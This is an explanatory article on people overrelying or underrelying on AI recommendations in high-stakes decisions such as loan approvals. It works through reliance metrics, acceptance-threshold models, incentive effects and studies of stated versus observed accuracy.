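# Overreliance on AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions: when people accept advice they could check

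## The decision, and what counts as relying too much

A person overrelies on an AI system when they accept a wrong recommendation from it. This is clearest in decisions with two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or invite a job candidate to interview. The system recommends one answer, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. Organisations use human reviewers largely in the hope that they will catch the system's mistakes, but reviewers often miss them. Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, which is called underreliance. It is just as serious as overreliance when refusing a good loan costs as much as granting a bad one.

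Suppose an applicant asks for a four-year loan of $18,000. The reviewer has three months of bank statements, a credit report, and an application form that gives a monthly income of $4,600 and lists one car loan. The system recommends approval at the top of her screen. She can accept within seconds, or she can first open the bank statements, which show a salary of $3,900 a month and a payment on the fifth of every month to a lender the form does not mention. Finding these discrepancies takes about ten minutes and no special training. Those minutes are the cost of checking, meaning the time and effort she spends to judge the case independently of the recommendation.

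The applicant may lose her job next spring and default on a loan that every document supported, and no amount of reading would reveal this in advance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow none. A system that never compares the form with the bank statements will make systematic errors. A careful reviewer can catch those, but she can't foresee a layoff any better than the system can.

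### Four outcomes

The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it by deciding against it. Because the decision has only two possible answers, she is correct if she accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and overriding right advice is underreliance.

Not all researchers use these terms this way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes that use different names for switching from a wrong answer to the system's right one: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers, most of them published since 2023, and found no agreed set of measures. Overreliance figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

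Reliance is also distinct from trust, which is an attitude rather than something a person does. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is his best option.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists described both errors well before current AI. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked on cockpit automation, used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at other available evidence. This bias leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it.

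*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six prompts that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these on average.

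According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the results should "set off alarm bells". But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid is a poor explanation for why they followed its wrong prompts.

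Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business-school applicants later performed. In the first study, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Across five studies with 2,367 participants, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

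Both findings can be true because they concern different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make a single choice covering all ten forecasts, with the model's mistakes fresh in mind and nothing else to attend to. Skitka's students never chose whether to have the aid, and they reacted to one prompt at a time with a joystick in one hand. A loan officer who argues against buying a system could well be accepting its recommendations without checking them a few months later, and she can also make both errors in the same afternoon.

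### One hundred files

Suppose the system recommends an answer on each of 100 loan files and is wrong on 20. The reviewer accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 72 of the 80 right ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, is 88%. Overreliance is 80%, or 16 of the 20 files where the system was wrong, and underreliance is 10%, or 8 of the 80 files where it was right. The denominator matters because the same 16 mistakes are only 16% of all files. The final decision is correct in 72 + 4 = 76 files. The human in charge made the results worse, since the system alone would have been correct in 80.

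Her overrides account for the loss. Four of the twelve corrected a mistake, and eight introduced one. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding improves the results only when more than half of the overrides are right, and only a third of hers were.

An agreement rate says little about accuracy by itself. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how far the two can come apart. A reviewer who accepts 88% of the recommendations of a system that is right 80% of the time can finish anywhere between 68% and 92% correct, depending on which twelve she overrides. If she picked the twelve at random, her expected accuracy would be

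$$0.88 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.20 = 72.8\%.$$

Her 76% is better than that, so her overrides fall on the system's errors somewhat more often than they would by chance. There is also a minimum rate of agreement, because a reviewer who agrees with this system in fewer than 60 files out of 100 cannot reach 80%, however well she chooses which ones to override.

Many researchers measure appropriate reliance by adding up the two good outcomes, but this sum can rise simply because people accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

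### Asking for an answer first

The table of 100 files leaves out what the reviewer would have decided on her own. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she may have given up a correct view of the case, or she may have made the same mistake already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a procedure from older research on human advice, in which people decide, then see the recommendation, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the recommendation differ, and report two shares:

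$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

A perfect score is 100% on both. Suppose the loan reviewer had written down her own answer for each of the 100 files beforehand and been right on 68.

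| First answer | Recommendation | Files | Final decision follows the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

Her relative AI reliance is 16 out of 24, or 67%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 12, or 33%. Of the 16 wrong recommendations she accepted, eight matched a mistake she had already made, so she abandoned a right answer only in the other eight.

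The table also shows that the agreement rate is misleading. When she and the system disagreed, she accepted its answer two-thirds of the time, whether it was right (16 of 24) or wrong (8 of 12), so she could not tell good advice from bad. She did better than the 72.8% expected from random overrides because of the knowledge already in her first answers.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two measures. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer, here 24 out of 36. Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of those cases in which the person's final answer is correct, here 20 out of 36, or 56%. Following the system in all 36 would have given 67% accuracy.

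Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave no explanations, participants kept 72% of their right answers against wrong advice, but changed only 30% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. The researchers interpreted the 30% as severe underreliance. However, although the AI was 86% accurate in general, they had chosen the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants working alone scored about 55% and would have scored 50% by always following the AI, so their reluctance to follow it was reasonable for those reviews, whatever the cause.

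Asking people to answer before they see the recommendation has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer because they have already given it, and that in much real work people receive the recommendation together with the case. A loan officer, for example, rarely records a decision before seeing the recommendation. Even so, 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a first answer, and 20 used lay people instead of professionals.

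### When a sensible policy ends badly

If a reviewer knows that the system is right on 80 files in 100 and that she is right on 68, and she has no practical way to tell which recommendations are wrong, her best policy is to accept them all. By the usual definition her overreliance is 100%, because she accepts all 20 wrong recommendations, yet any other policy available to her would lead to more mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues give an extreme version of this case, taken from earlier work on automation, in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person is right half the time. Always relying on the machine is appropriate there, even though the person will occasionally accept an error.

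Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways of grading a decision. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice the person accepted turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether she could expect to do better by following the system or her own judgement, given what she knew at the time. A decision can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, a reviewer who overrides the system on a whim and happens to catch an error does well by outcome and badly by strategy.

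This does not excuse every accepted error. The bank statements in the loan file plainly showed the gap between the stated salary and the deposits. Whether skipping the statements was a reasonable policy depends on how often such gaps occur, what a bad loan costs and whether finding a gap is worth ten minutes. Schemmer and colleagues raise in passing an objection that does not depend on this calculation, which is that the human has a duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions. Even if accepting the system's advice is right on average, that does not help an applicant whom it wrongly rejects.

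### Relying at the wrong rate, or in the wrong files

The usual definition can even point to the wrong remedy. Of the reviewer's 24 mistakes in the 100 files, 16 came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that she should rely on the system less. But if she had accepted every recommendation, she would have made only 20 mistakes, which suggests that she should rely on it more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction across published experiments and proposed a measure that removes it.

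They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the system when its recommendation differs from her own first answer. For the loan reviewer this is 24 out of 36, or 67%. They then compare four scores, which in this example are simply numbers of correct decisions:

- the baseline $R_\varnothing$, the better of always following the system and always keeping one's own first answer;
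- the benchmark $R$, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the file and both answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right;
- the score $R^m$ of the same ideal decision-maker when she has to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did;
- the real person's score $B$.

The distance from $R$ down to $B$ then splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}.$$

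Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that 12 of the 36 disputed files concern self-employed applicants, whose income the system handles badly, so that the reviewer's first answer is right in nine of the 12. In the other 24, the system is right 21 times. An ideal decision-maker would keep her own answer for the self-employed and follow the system elsewhere. She would get 30 of the 36 right, and adding the 56 files on which both answers were right from the start gives $R = 86$. The baseline is the system's own 80. The real reviewer also followed the system in 24 of the disputed files, so her reliance loss is zero. She got 76 files right, ten fewer than the ideal, entirely because she followed the system in the wrong files. Reminding her how accurate the system is would not help, but telling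 her that it struggles with self-employed applicants might help a good deal.

Without the pattern, nothing in the files would show when the system was wrong. The best policy would then be to follow it in all 36 disputed files, so a reliance level of 67% would be too low. The same reviewer, making the same decisions, would be underrelying, but her overreliance would still be 80% by the conventional measure.

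Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Participants followed it more often than the best rate, as the original paper had suggested, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Lai and Tan's experiment used fake hotel reviews, and the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the system. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation came closer to the right reliance level than those who saw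 it at once, but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow it on.

The method needs a first answer, or an estimate of one, and it suits choices between two answers better than choices along a scale. The main estimates also assume that an ideal decision-maker could have known the correct answer in each case, which exaggerates how much discrimination was possible. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions. In these experiments, the score counts right and wrong answers but not the time taken to reach them.

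### Whether the experiments themselves encourage overreliance

Participants in this research typically work through 20 to 50 similar cases in one sitting, and they may get tired or bored and start to click through. Zelun Tony Zhang and three colleagues in Munich tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They gave 47 people 50 short biographies and asked them to pick each person's occupation from a list of five, with a model's prediction shown above the text. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance from block to block. Some participants did all the blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between blocks. Within each group, some participants saw highlighted words as an explanation.

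Overreliance rose as the series went on. In a regression estimate, people in the single session accepted about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block and about 60% in the last. The time they spent on a biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. This is consistent with long series wearing people down.

The short sessions should then have helped, but if anything, people in them accepted wrong predictions more often. Only those who had short sessions and no explanations showed a slight decline over the series, and the authors advise caution about that result because there were so few participants. They suspect that the short sessions didn't give people a rest, since participants complained about how many there were. Another possible explanation they give for the rise is that people trust a system more the longer they use it, however the work is arranged. Some of that trust would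 be justified, since 40 of the 50 predictions were correct.

So the experiment gives some reason to think that common study designs inflate overreliance figures, but it doesn't show by how much. The size of the effect matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A long run of similar cases is unlike a doctor's occasional hard diagnosis, but it is closer to the work of a loan officer, who may well get through fifty files in a day.

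## When accepting without checking pays

Checking the bank statements is worth ten minutes of the loan reviewer's time only if it improves her decision enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled this as a choice between accepting the recommendation, which takes no time or effort, and setting it aside to work through the case herself, which takes both. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the model to argue that even a perfectly rational person with complete information would accept advice that is worse than her own judgement.

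### The acceptance rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the recommendation is right, and $h$ the probability that the reviewer is right if she works through the case herself. A right decision brings her a reward $g$ and a wrong one a penalty $b$. Checking costs her $c$ however the decision turns out. If she accepts, she can expect

$$pg - (1-p)b = p(g+b) - b.$$

If she checks, she can expect

$$hg - (1-h)b - c = h(g+b) - b - c.$$

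Accepting is at least as good when the upper expression is no smaller than the lower one. The $-b$ cancels, and dividing by $g+b$ gives

$$p \ge h - \frac{c}{g+b}.$$

Her stakes are $g+b$, the difference between being right and being wrong. Checking is worthwhile when the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the stakes, is greater than what she gives up to check.

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, the reviewer would be right 85% of the time, $g$ and $b$ are both 1, and checking subtracts 0.2 from the value of a decision. The system's accuracy is above the threshold of 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75, so she should accept. Accepting yields an average of 0.6 per file and checking yields 0.5, even though she would make fewer mistakes on her own. If the stakes are ten times larger and checking still subtracts 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.84 and she should check, for an average of 6.8 instead of 6.0.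 Checking becomes the better choice once the stakes are more than double the original ones.

Holstein and colleagues call her acceptance in the low-stakes case overreliance because her own judgement is better than the AI's. This differs from the usual definition, since most of the recommendations she accepts there are right. They point out that larger stakes narrow the gap between $p$ and $h$ at which she still accepts, but that the gap closes completely only when checking takes no effort. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake should accept some doubtful advice. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, where the effort of checking cancels out half the reward for a right answer and $b$ equals $g$, such a reviewer accepts any recommendation with at least a 75% chance of being right.

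The rule applies to each file separately if the system reports how confident it is. A system that is 80% accurate overall might be 95% accurate on two-thirds of the files and 50% accurate on the rest. A reviewer who is 85% accurate on both groups, and can tell them apart, would accept the system's answers on the first group and check the second. About 92% of the final decisions would then be right, more than she or the system would get right alone.

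Bansal and colleagues conclude that the most accurate system isn't always the best one to work with, because its accuracy on files that people will check anyway adds nothing. They trained models to maximise the joint payoff instead of accuracy. The expected payoff, calculated from the models' confidence, usually rose, but the payoff calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell on all four real datasets.

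### Unequal costs

So far a wrong approval has cost as much as a wrong refusal. In lending it rarely does. Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $9,000 if not, while a refusal earns nothing. If the probability of repayment is $r$, approval pays when

$$1{,}000\,r \ge 9{,}000\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \ge 0.9.$$

An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying will probably repay, but the lender would lose $500 on average by approving the loan.

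Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether accepting without checking pays, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost a lender different amounts. A system could be right on 80% of loan files while one in five of its approvals ended in default, and accepting those approvals would lose the lender an average of $1,000 per loan. The reviewer needs to know the error rates for approvals and refusals separately.

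The value of a check also depends on what the system recommended. Suppose 5% of its approvals and 5% of its refusals are wrong, and reading the documents would expose half the errors in each group. Checking an approval is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $9,000 = $225 to the lender, and checking a refusal is worth $25. If the reviewer's time costs $40 per file, the lender should have her check the approvals and accept every refusal. This calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused.

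### The reviewer's stakes and the lender's

A reviewer who earns a flat fee per file is paid the same whether she is right or wrong. If nothing else about the outcome matters to her, $g$ and $b$ are both zero, and if checking takes any effort, she does best to accept every recommendation, however inaccurate the system. Few employees are that indifferent. They may fear dismissal or care about the applicant, and $g$ and $b$ include these motives too. But the fear of dismissal only counts if someone is likely to discover the mistake. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where checking takes a lot of effort and the rewards for accuracy are weak, and they are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation.

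In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model the worker's interests separately from the institution's. The worker can do the task alone, accept the AI's output unchecked, or check it for errors first. In their example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and it bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

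Suppose that doing the task subtracts 2 from the worker's payoff, and that she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that looking for them isn't worthwhile for her. Her acceptance threshold is 0.75 − 2/14, or about 0.61. The institution's is 0.75 − 0.6/26, or about 0.73. The AI's 65% lies between them, so accepting its output benefits her and harms the institution, even though her reasoning is sound.

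Thresholds like these can also cause a better system to lead to worse decisions. The reviewer in the earlier example is right 85% of the time and accepts the system's advice without checking once its accuracy reaches 75%. If the system is right 74% of the time, she checks every file, and 85% of the final decisions are right. If an upgrade raises the system's accuracy to 76%, she stops checking, and only 76% of the final decisions are right. The upgrade makes her slightly better off, but the system would have to reach 85% for the decisions to be as good as before. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their more general model, where a more capable AI can lower the value of a worker's output to the institution.

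They also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's diagnoses. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone on 14. With the AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time per case. This looks like the model's trade of accuracy for time, but a difference of two cases for one clinician is only an illustration.

Blame can also distort the stakes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, observe that a manager who turns down a good job candidate may suffer few consequences, because nobody sees how well the candidate would have performed. The same is true of refusing a loan applicant who would have repaid. Suppose a default costs the reviewer $99 of her bonus and refusing a good applicant costs her $1. She should then approve only applicants who are at least 99% likely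 to repay, by the same calculation as the lender's. She would refuse someone with a 95% chance, even though that loan is worth $500 to the lender on average. She would also have almost no reason to check a recommendation to refuse.

### When overriding carries its own cost

The acceptance rule assumes that a mistake is equally bad for the reviewer whether or not the system recommended it. McLaughlin and Spiess drop this assumption. In their model, the recommendation gives the reviewer information about the applicant, but she also uses it as a reference point for judging the result. If she overrides it and is wrong, she suffers an extra loss that she would not have suffered if the system had recommended the same mistake. For example, a doctor who harms a patient after departing from an algorithm's advice may attract more scrutiny than one who does so by following it.

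Let $G$ be the cost of refusing a good loan, here $1,000, and $L$ the cost of granting a bad one, here $9,000. With no extra losses, she should approve any applicant whose risk of default is at most $G/(G+L)$, or 10%. Now add a loss $\Delta_G$ if she refuses a good applicant whom the system recommended approving, and a loss $\Delta_L$ if she approves an applicant against its advice and the borrower defaults. The highest risk she will approve becomes

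$$\frac{G+\Delta_G}{G+L+\Delta_G} \ \text{ if the system recommends approval}, \qquad \frac{G}{G+L+\Delta_L} \ \text{ if it recommends refusal}.$$

McLaughlin and Spiess derive such losses from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses relative to a reference point weigh more than gains of the same size. If losses weigh twice as much, $\Delta_G$ is $1,000 and $\Delta_L$ is $9,000. The reviewer then approves applicants with a risk of up to 18% when the system recommends approval, but only up to about 5% when it recommends refusal.

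The lender follows the system when it refuses an applicant with an 8% risk, who would be worth $200 to her on average, and when it approves one with a 15% risk, who would cost her $500 on average. She estimated both risks herself after looking at the file and taking the recommendation into account, so she isn't deferring to better information. Making the file easier to check wouldn't change her decisions.

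If overriding a recommendation brings no extra loss and the reviewer interprets the recommendation correctly, seeing it can't make her decisions worse on average. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this guarantee no longer holds when overriding does bring an extra loss. If that loss is large and the system has much less information than the reviewer, the lender may do better to show her no recommendation. They suggest that the system should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

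They also consider a fixed cost for every override, right or wrong, such as a form the reviewer must fill in. Once that cost is as large as her own loss from refusing a good applicant, she will accept a recommendation to refuse even if she is certain that the applicant would repay. If she stands to lose only $1, very little paperwork is enough to have this effect.

But reluctance to override the system isn't always harmful. The reviewer who fears blame for defaults approves too few loans. If the system's recommendations reflect the lender's costs, her reluctance to override an approval may bring her decisions closer to what the lender wants. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is theoretical, and the field studies they cite are consistent with it but don't test it directly.

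### Checking as a search for errors

The reviewer in the earlier example of 100 files can check a recommendation by comparing the application form with bank statements, which is easier than judging the whole case from scratch. She can then keep the recommendation unless she finds something wrong with it. The acceptance rule leaves out this option because it treats checking as solving the case alone. Since she was less accurate than the system on her own, under the rule she should accept every recommendation, however high the stakes.

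Suppose that a check leads her to override a wrong recommendation with probability $d$ and a right one with probability $f$. If both kinds of error cost the same, checking pays when

$$\big[(1-p)\,d - p\,f\big](g+b) > c.$$

With $p$ at 0.80, $d$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.02, checking raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. At the original stakes, where $g+b$ is 2, this is worth 0.168, slightly less than the cost of 0.2. At stakes ten times larger it is worth 1.68, so she should check even if, working alone, she would be less accurate than the system. The benefit depends on whether her checks tend to catch wrong recommendations and leave right ones alone. The reviewer of the 100 files introduced more mistakes than she corrected, so higher stakes would have made her overrides more harmful.

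Checking can also be a matter of degree. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to search an AI's draft for an error. In his main example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking isn't worth the time if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and if 1% do, less than one minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. Over this range, a better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through.

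### What the rule leaves out

A reviewer can apply the rule only if she knows how often the system is right and how often she would be right herself. Lijo calculates that the worker would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. So a reviewer can justify accepting drafts unchecked only after she, or someone she relies on, has checked many of them.

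Misjudging the error rate can waste a lot of time. In Lijo's example with errors in 10% of drafts, a worker who believes the rate is 1% saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost to missed errors is included. Overestimating the rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. The worker may never notice the larger loss, since it often falls on someone else.

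Habit is harder to fit into the rule. Skitka's students followed most of the false prompts, although checking one took only a glance at the gauges. Even a glance, though, may have taken attention they needed for the joystick. The rule also leaves out persuasion. An explanation might convince a reviewer that a wrong recommendation is right without making it any easier to check, and she would then accept it because she believed it. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their version leaves out cognitive biases and differences in people's attitude to risk.

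The rule can also be made to explain any case of someone accepting bad advice, because one can always say that checking must have seemed like too much effort, and nobody can directly observe how much effort it seemed to take. The rule is informative only if researchers change one factor in it, hold the others fixed and see whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

### What the rule predicts

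If people follow this rule, they should accept more of a system's recommendations, including the wrong ones, when they learn that it is more accurate or lose confidence in their own judgement. Someone who can only accept the advice or solve the case alone should switch abruptly at their threshold, but a group should shift gradually because its members have different thresholds. If people believed what they were told about a system's accuracy but accepted its advice equally often at 60% and 95%, that would count against the rule.

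Paying people more for right decisions, or penalizing them more for wrong ones, should lead them to check more, provided that checking improves the decision. These incentives should have little effect on people who cannot tell good advice from bad. Holstein and colleagues instead proposed a bonus for right answers that people reach by themselves, and tested it on 180 participants.

Bonuses for accuracy should also become less effective as systems improve. Suppose a check takes effort the reviewer values at $2, catches half of the system's errors, and never leads her to override a correct recommendation. If the system errs on 20% of files, a check raises her chance of being right by ten percentage points, so a bonus of $20 per correct decision is enough to make checking worthwhile for her. The bonus has to be $200 at an error rate of 2% and $2,000 at 0.2%. If each error cost the lender $9,000,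 a check at the 0.2% rate would still save it $9 on average, more than the $2 of effort, but the bonus needed to motivate the check would exceed the profit on the loan.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay depends only on accuracy and can't fall below zero, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The paper builds on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that research implies that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

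Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. On this view, an explanation shouldn't reduce overreliance if reading it takes as long as doing the task. They point to earlier reading comprehension experiments, in which the explanation took about as much effort to read as the passage. They predicted that an explanation would help more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and tested this with mazes.

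In the loan file, the reviewer would still need ten minutes to check the recommendation if the explanation were a paragraph about the applicant's sound finances. If it were a line showing the stated income of $4,600 next to the salary deposits of $3,900, she could check in a few seconds, and she should then catch more errors without rejecting more good advice. If an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong recommendations more often without letting them check the case any faster, persuasion is the more likely cause.

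## Stated accuracy, observed errors and confidence in one's own judgement

The reviewer can usually judge how likely the system is to be right from its stated accuracy, a single percentage calculated on past cases, and revise that estimate as she notices errors. But she has to guess how likely she is to be right herself.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. The system recommends refusing 100 applicants, but only 50 of those would default.

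| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| System recommends refusal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system classifies 850 + 50 = 900 applicants correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 90% accurate. But its approvals are right 94% of the time and its refusals only 50% of the time. A reviewer who applies the 90% to every file trusts the approvals slightly too little and the refusals far too much.

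The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the system is useful, because approving all 1,000 applicants would also be 90% accurate. If the lender gains $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $9,000 when one defaults, as in the earlier example, approving everyone earns $900,000 and loses $900,000. The system in the table earns $850,000 and loses $450,000, which leaves the lender $400,000 better off.

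The reviewer would save as much per file by checking approvals as by checking refusals, even though half the refusals are wrong. A perfect check of the 900 approvals would save 50 × $9,000 = $450,000, or $500 per file. A perfect check of the 100 refusals would recover 50 × $1,000 = $50,000, also $500 per file. The savings are equal because refusals are wrong nine times as often as approvals, but each error costs a ninth as much.

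Checks are never perfect, though, and an imperfect check is worth more on the approvals than on the refusals. If the reviewer catches half the errors among the approvals, she saves $225,000, and she would have to turn away 225 good applicants by mistake to cancel the gain. If she catches half the errors among the refusals, she recovers $25,000, and approving three applicants who then default would cost more than that.

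A stated accuracy also depends on who applies. Suppose the lender starts using the system in a town where 200 applicants in 1,000 would default. The system still catches half of them and turns away about one in 18 good applicants, as before. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to about 86%, but just 88% of its approvals are now right. Lending breaks even when 90% of approvals are right, so accepting them all would lose the lender about $144,000.

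Experience corrects only part of this. If the reviewer accepted every recommendation in the table, she would eventually see 50 defaults among 900 loans, but she would have no evidence about whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

### How people respond to stated and observed accuracy

People who follow the acceptance rule should accept more recommendations from a system they believe is more accurate. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this on 1,994 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about people who had been on real speed dates and predicted whether each one wanted to see their date again. After answering, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some groups that the model had been right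 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and gave one group no accuracy figure. All groups saw the same 40 predictions. The stated accuracies were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that gave identical predictions on the 40 cases.

People who were told the model was more accurate switched to its answer more often. After 20 cases, each participant saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still influenced them over the next 20 cases, but less than before.

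Yin and colleagues then varied the accuracy people observed. The stated accuracy still affected trust when the model had been right on all of the first 20 cases, but had at most a very small effect when it had been right on only 55% of them. A further experiment, which allowed a fair comparison between models that performed differently, showed that observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the accuracy stated at the start. People also seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They trusted it more if it had outscored them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

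Both comparisons fit the acceptance rule, but it is less clear how much 20 cases should count. Sixteen right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The researchers had measured the stated accuracies on 500 people. If the new cases were like the old ones, someone who knew this could simply pool the results. A stated accuracy of 95% would then become

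$$\frac{475 + 16}{500 + 20} = 94.4\%,$$

and one of 60% would become 60.8%. On this view the stated accuracy should have kept almost all of its influence.

People who had been told the model was 95% accurate had some reason to suspect that the new cases differed from those behind that figure, because a model that accurate would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right less than 2% of the time. If the new cases did differ, the 20 observed cases would be the better guide. Giving the stated figure less weight was therefore not clearly a mistake.

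*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same speed-dating task and again found that both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people followed a model. Observed accuracy had an especially large effect, which Rechkemmer and Yin think may be irrational because people had seen so few cases. Both experiments used lay people, small payments and models much simpler than current AI, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for how large they would be in a bank.

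### Better systems and less effort

In the previous section's example, a small improvement in the system led the reviewer to stop checking, so her final decisions got worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua looked for this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 résumés. He gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an AI system and randomly varied the system's quality.

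Recruiters with the better system judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept its recommended candidate automatically. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who presumably had the most to contribute by reading the résumés themselves.

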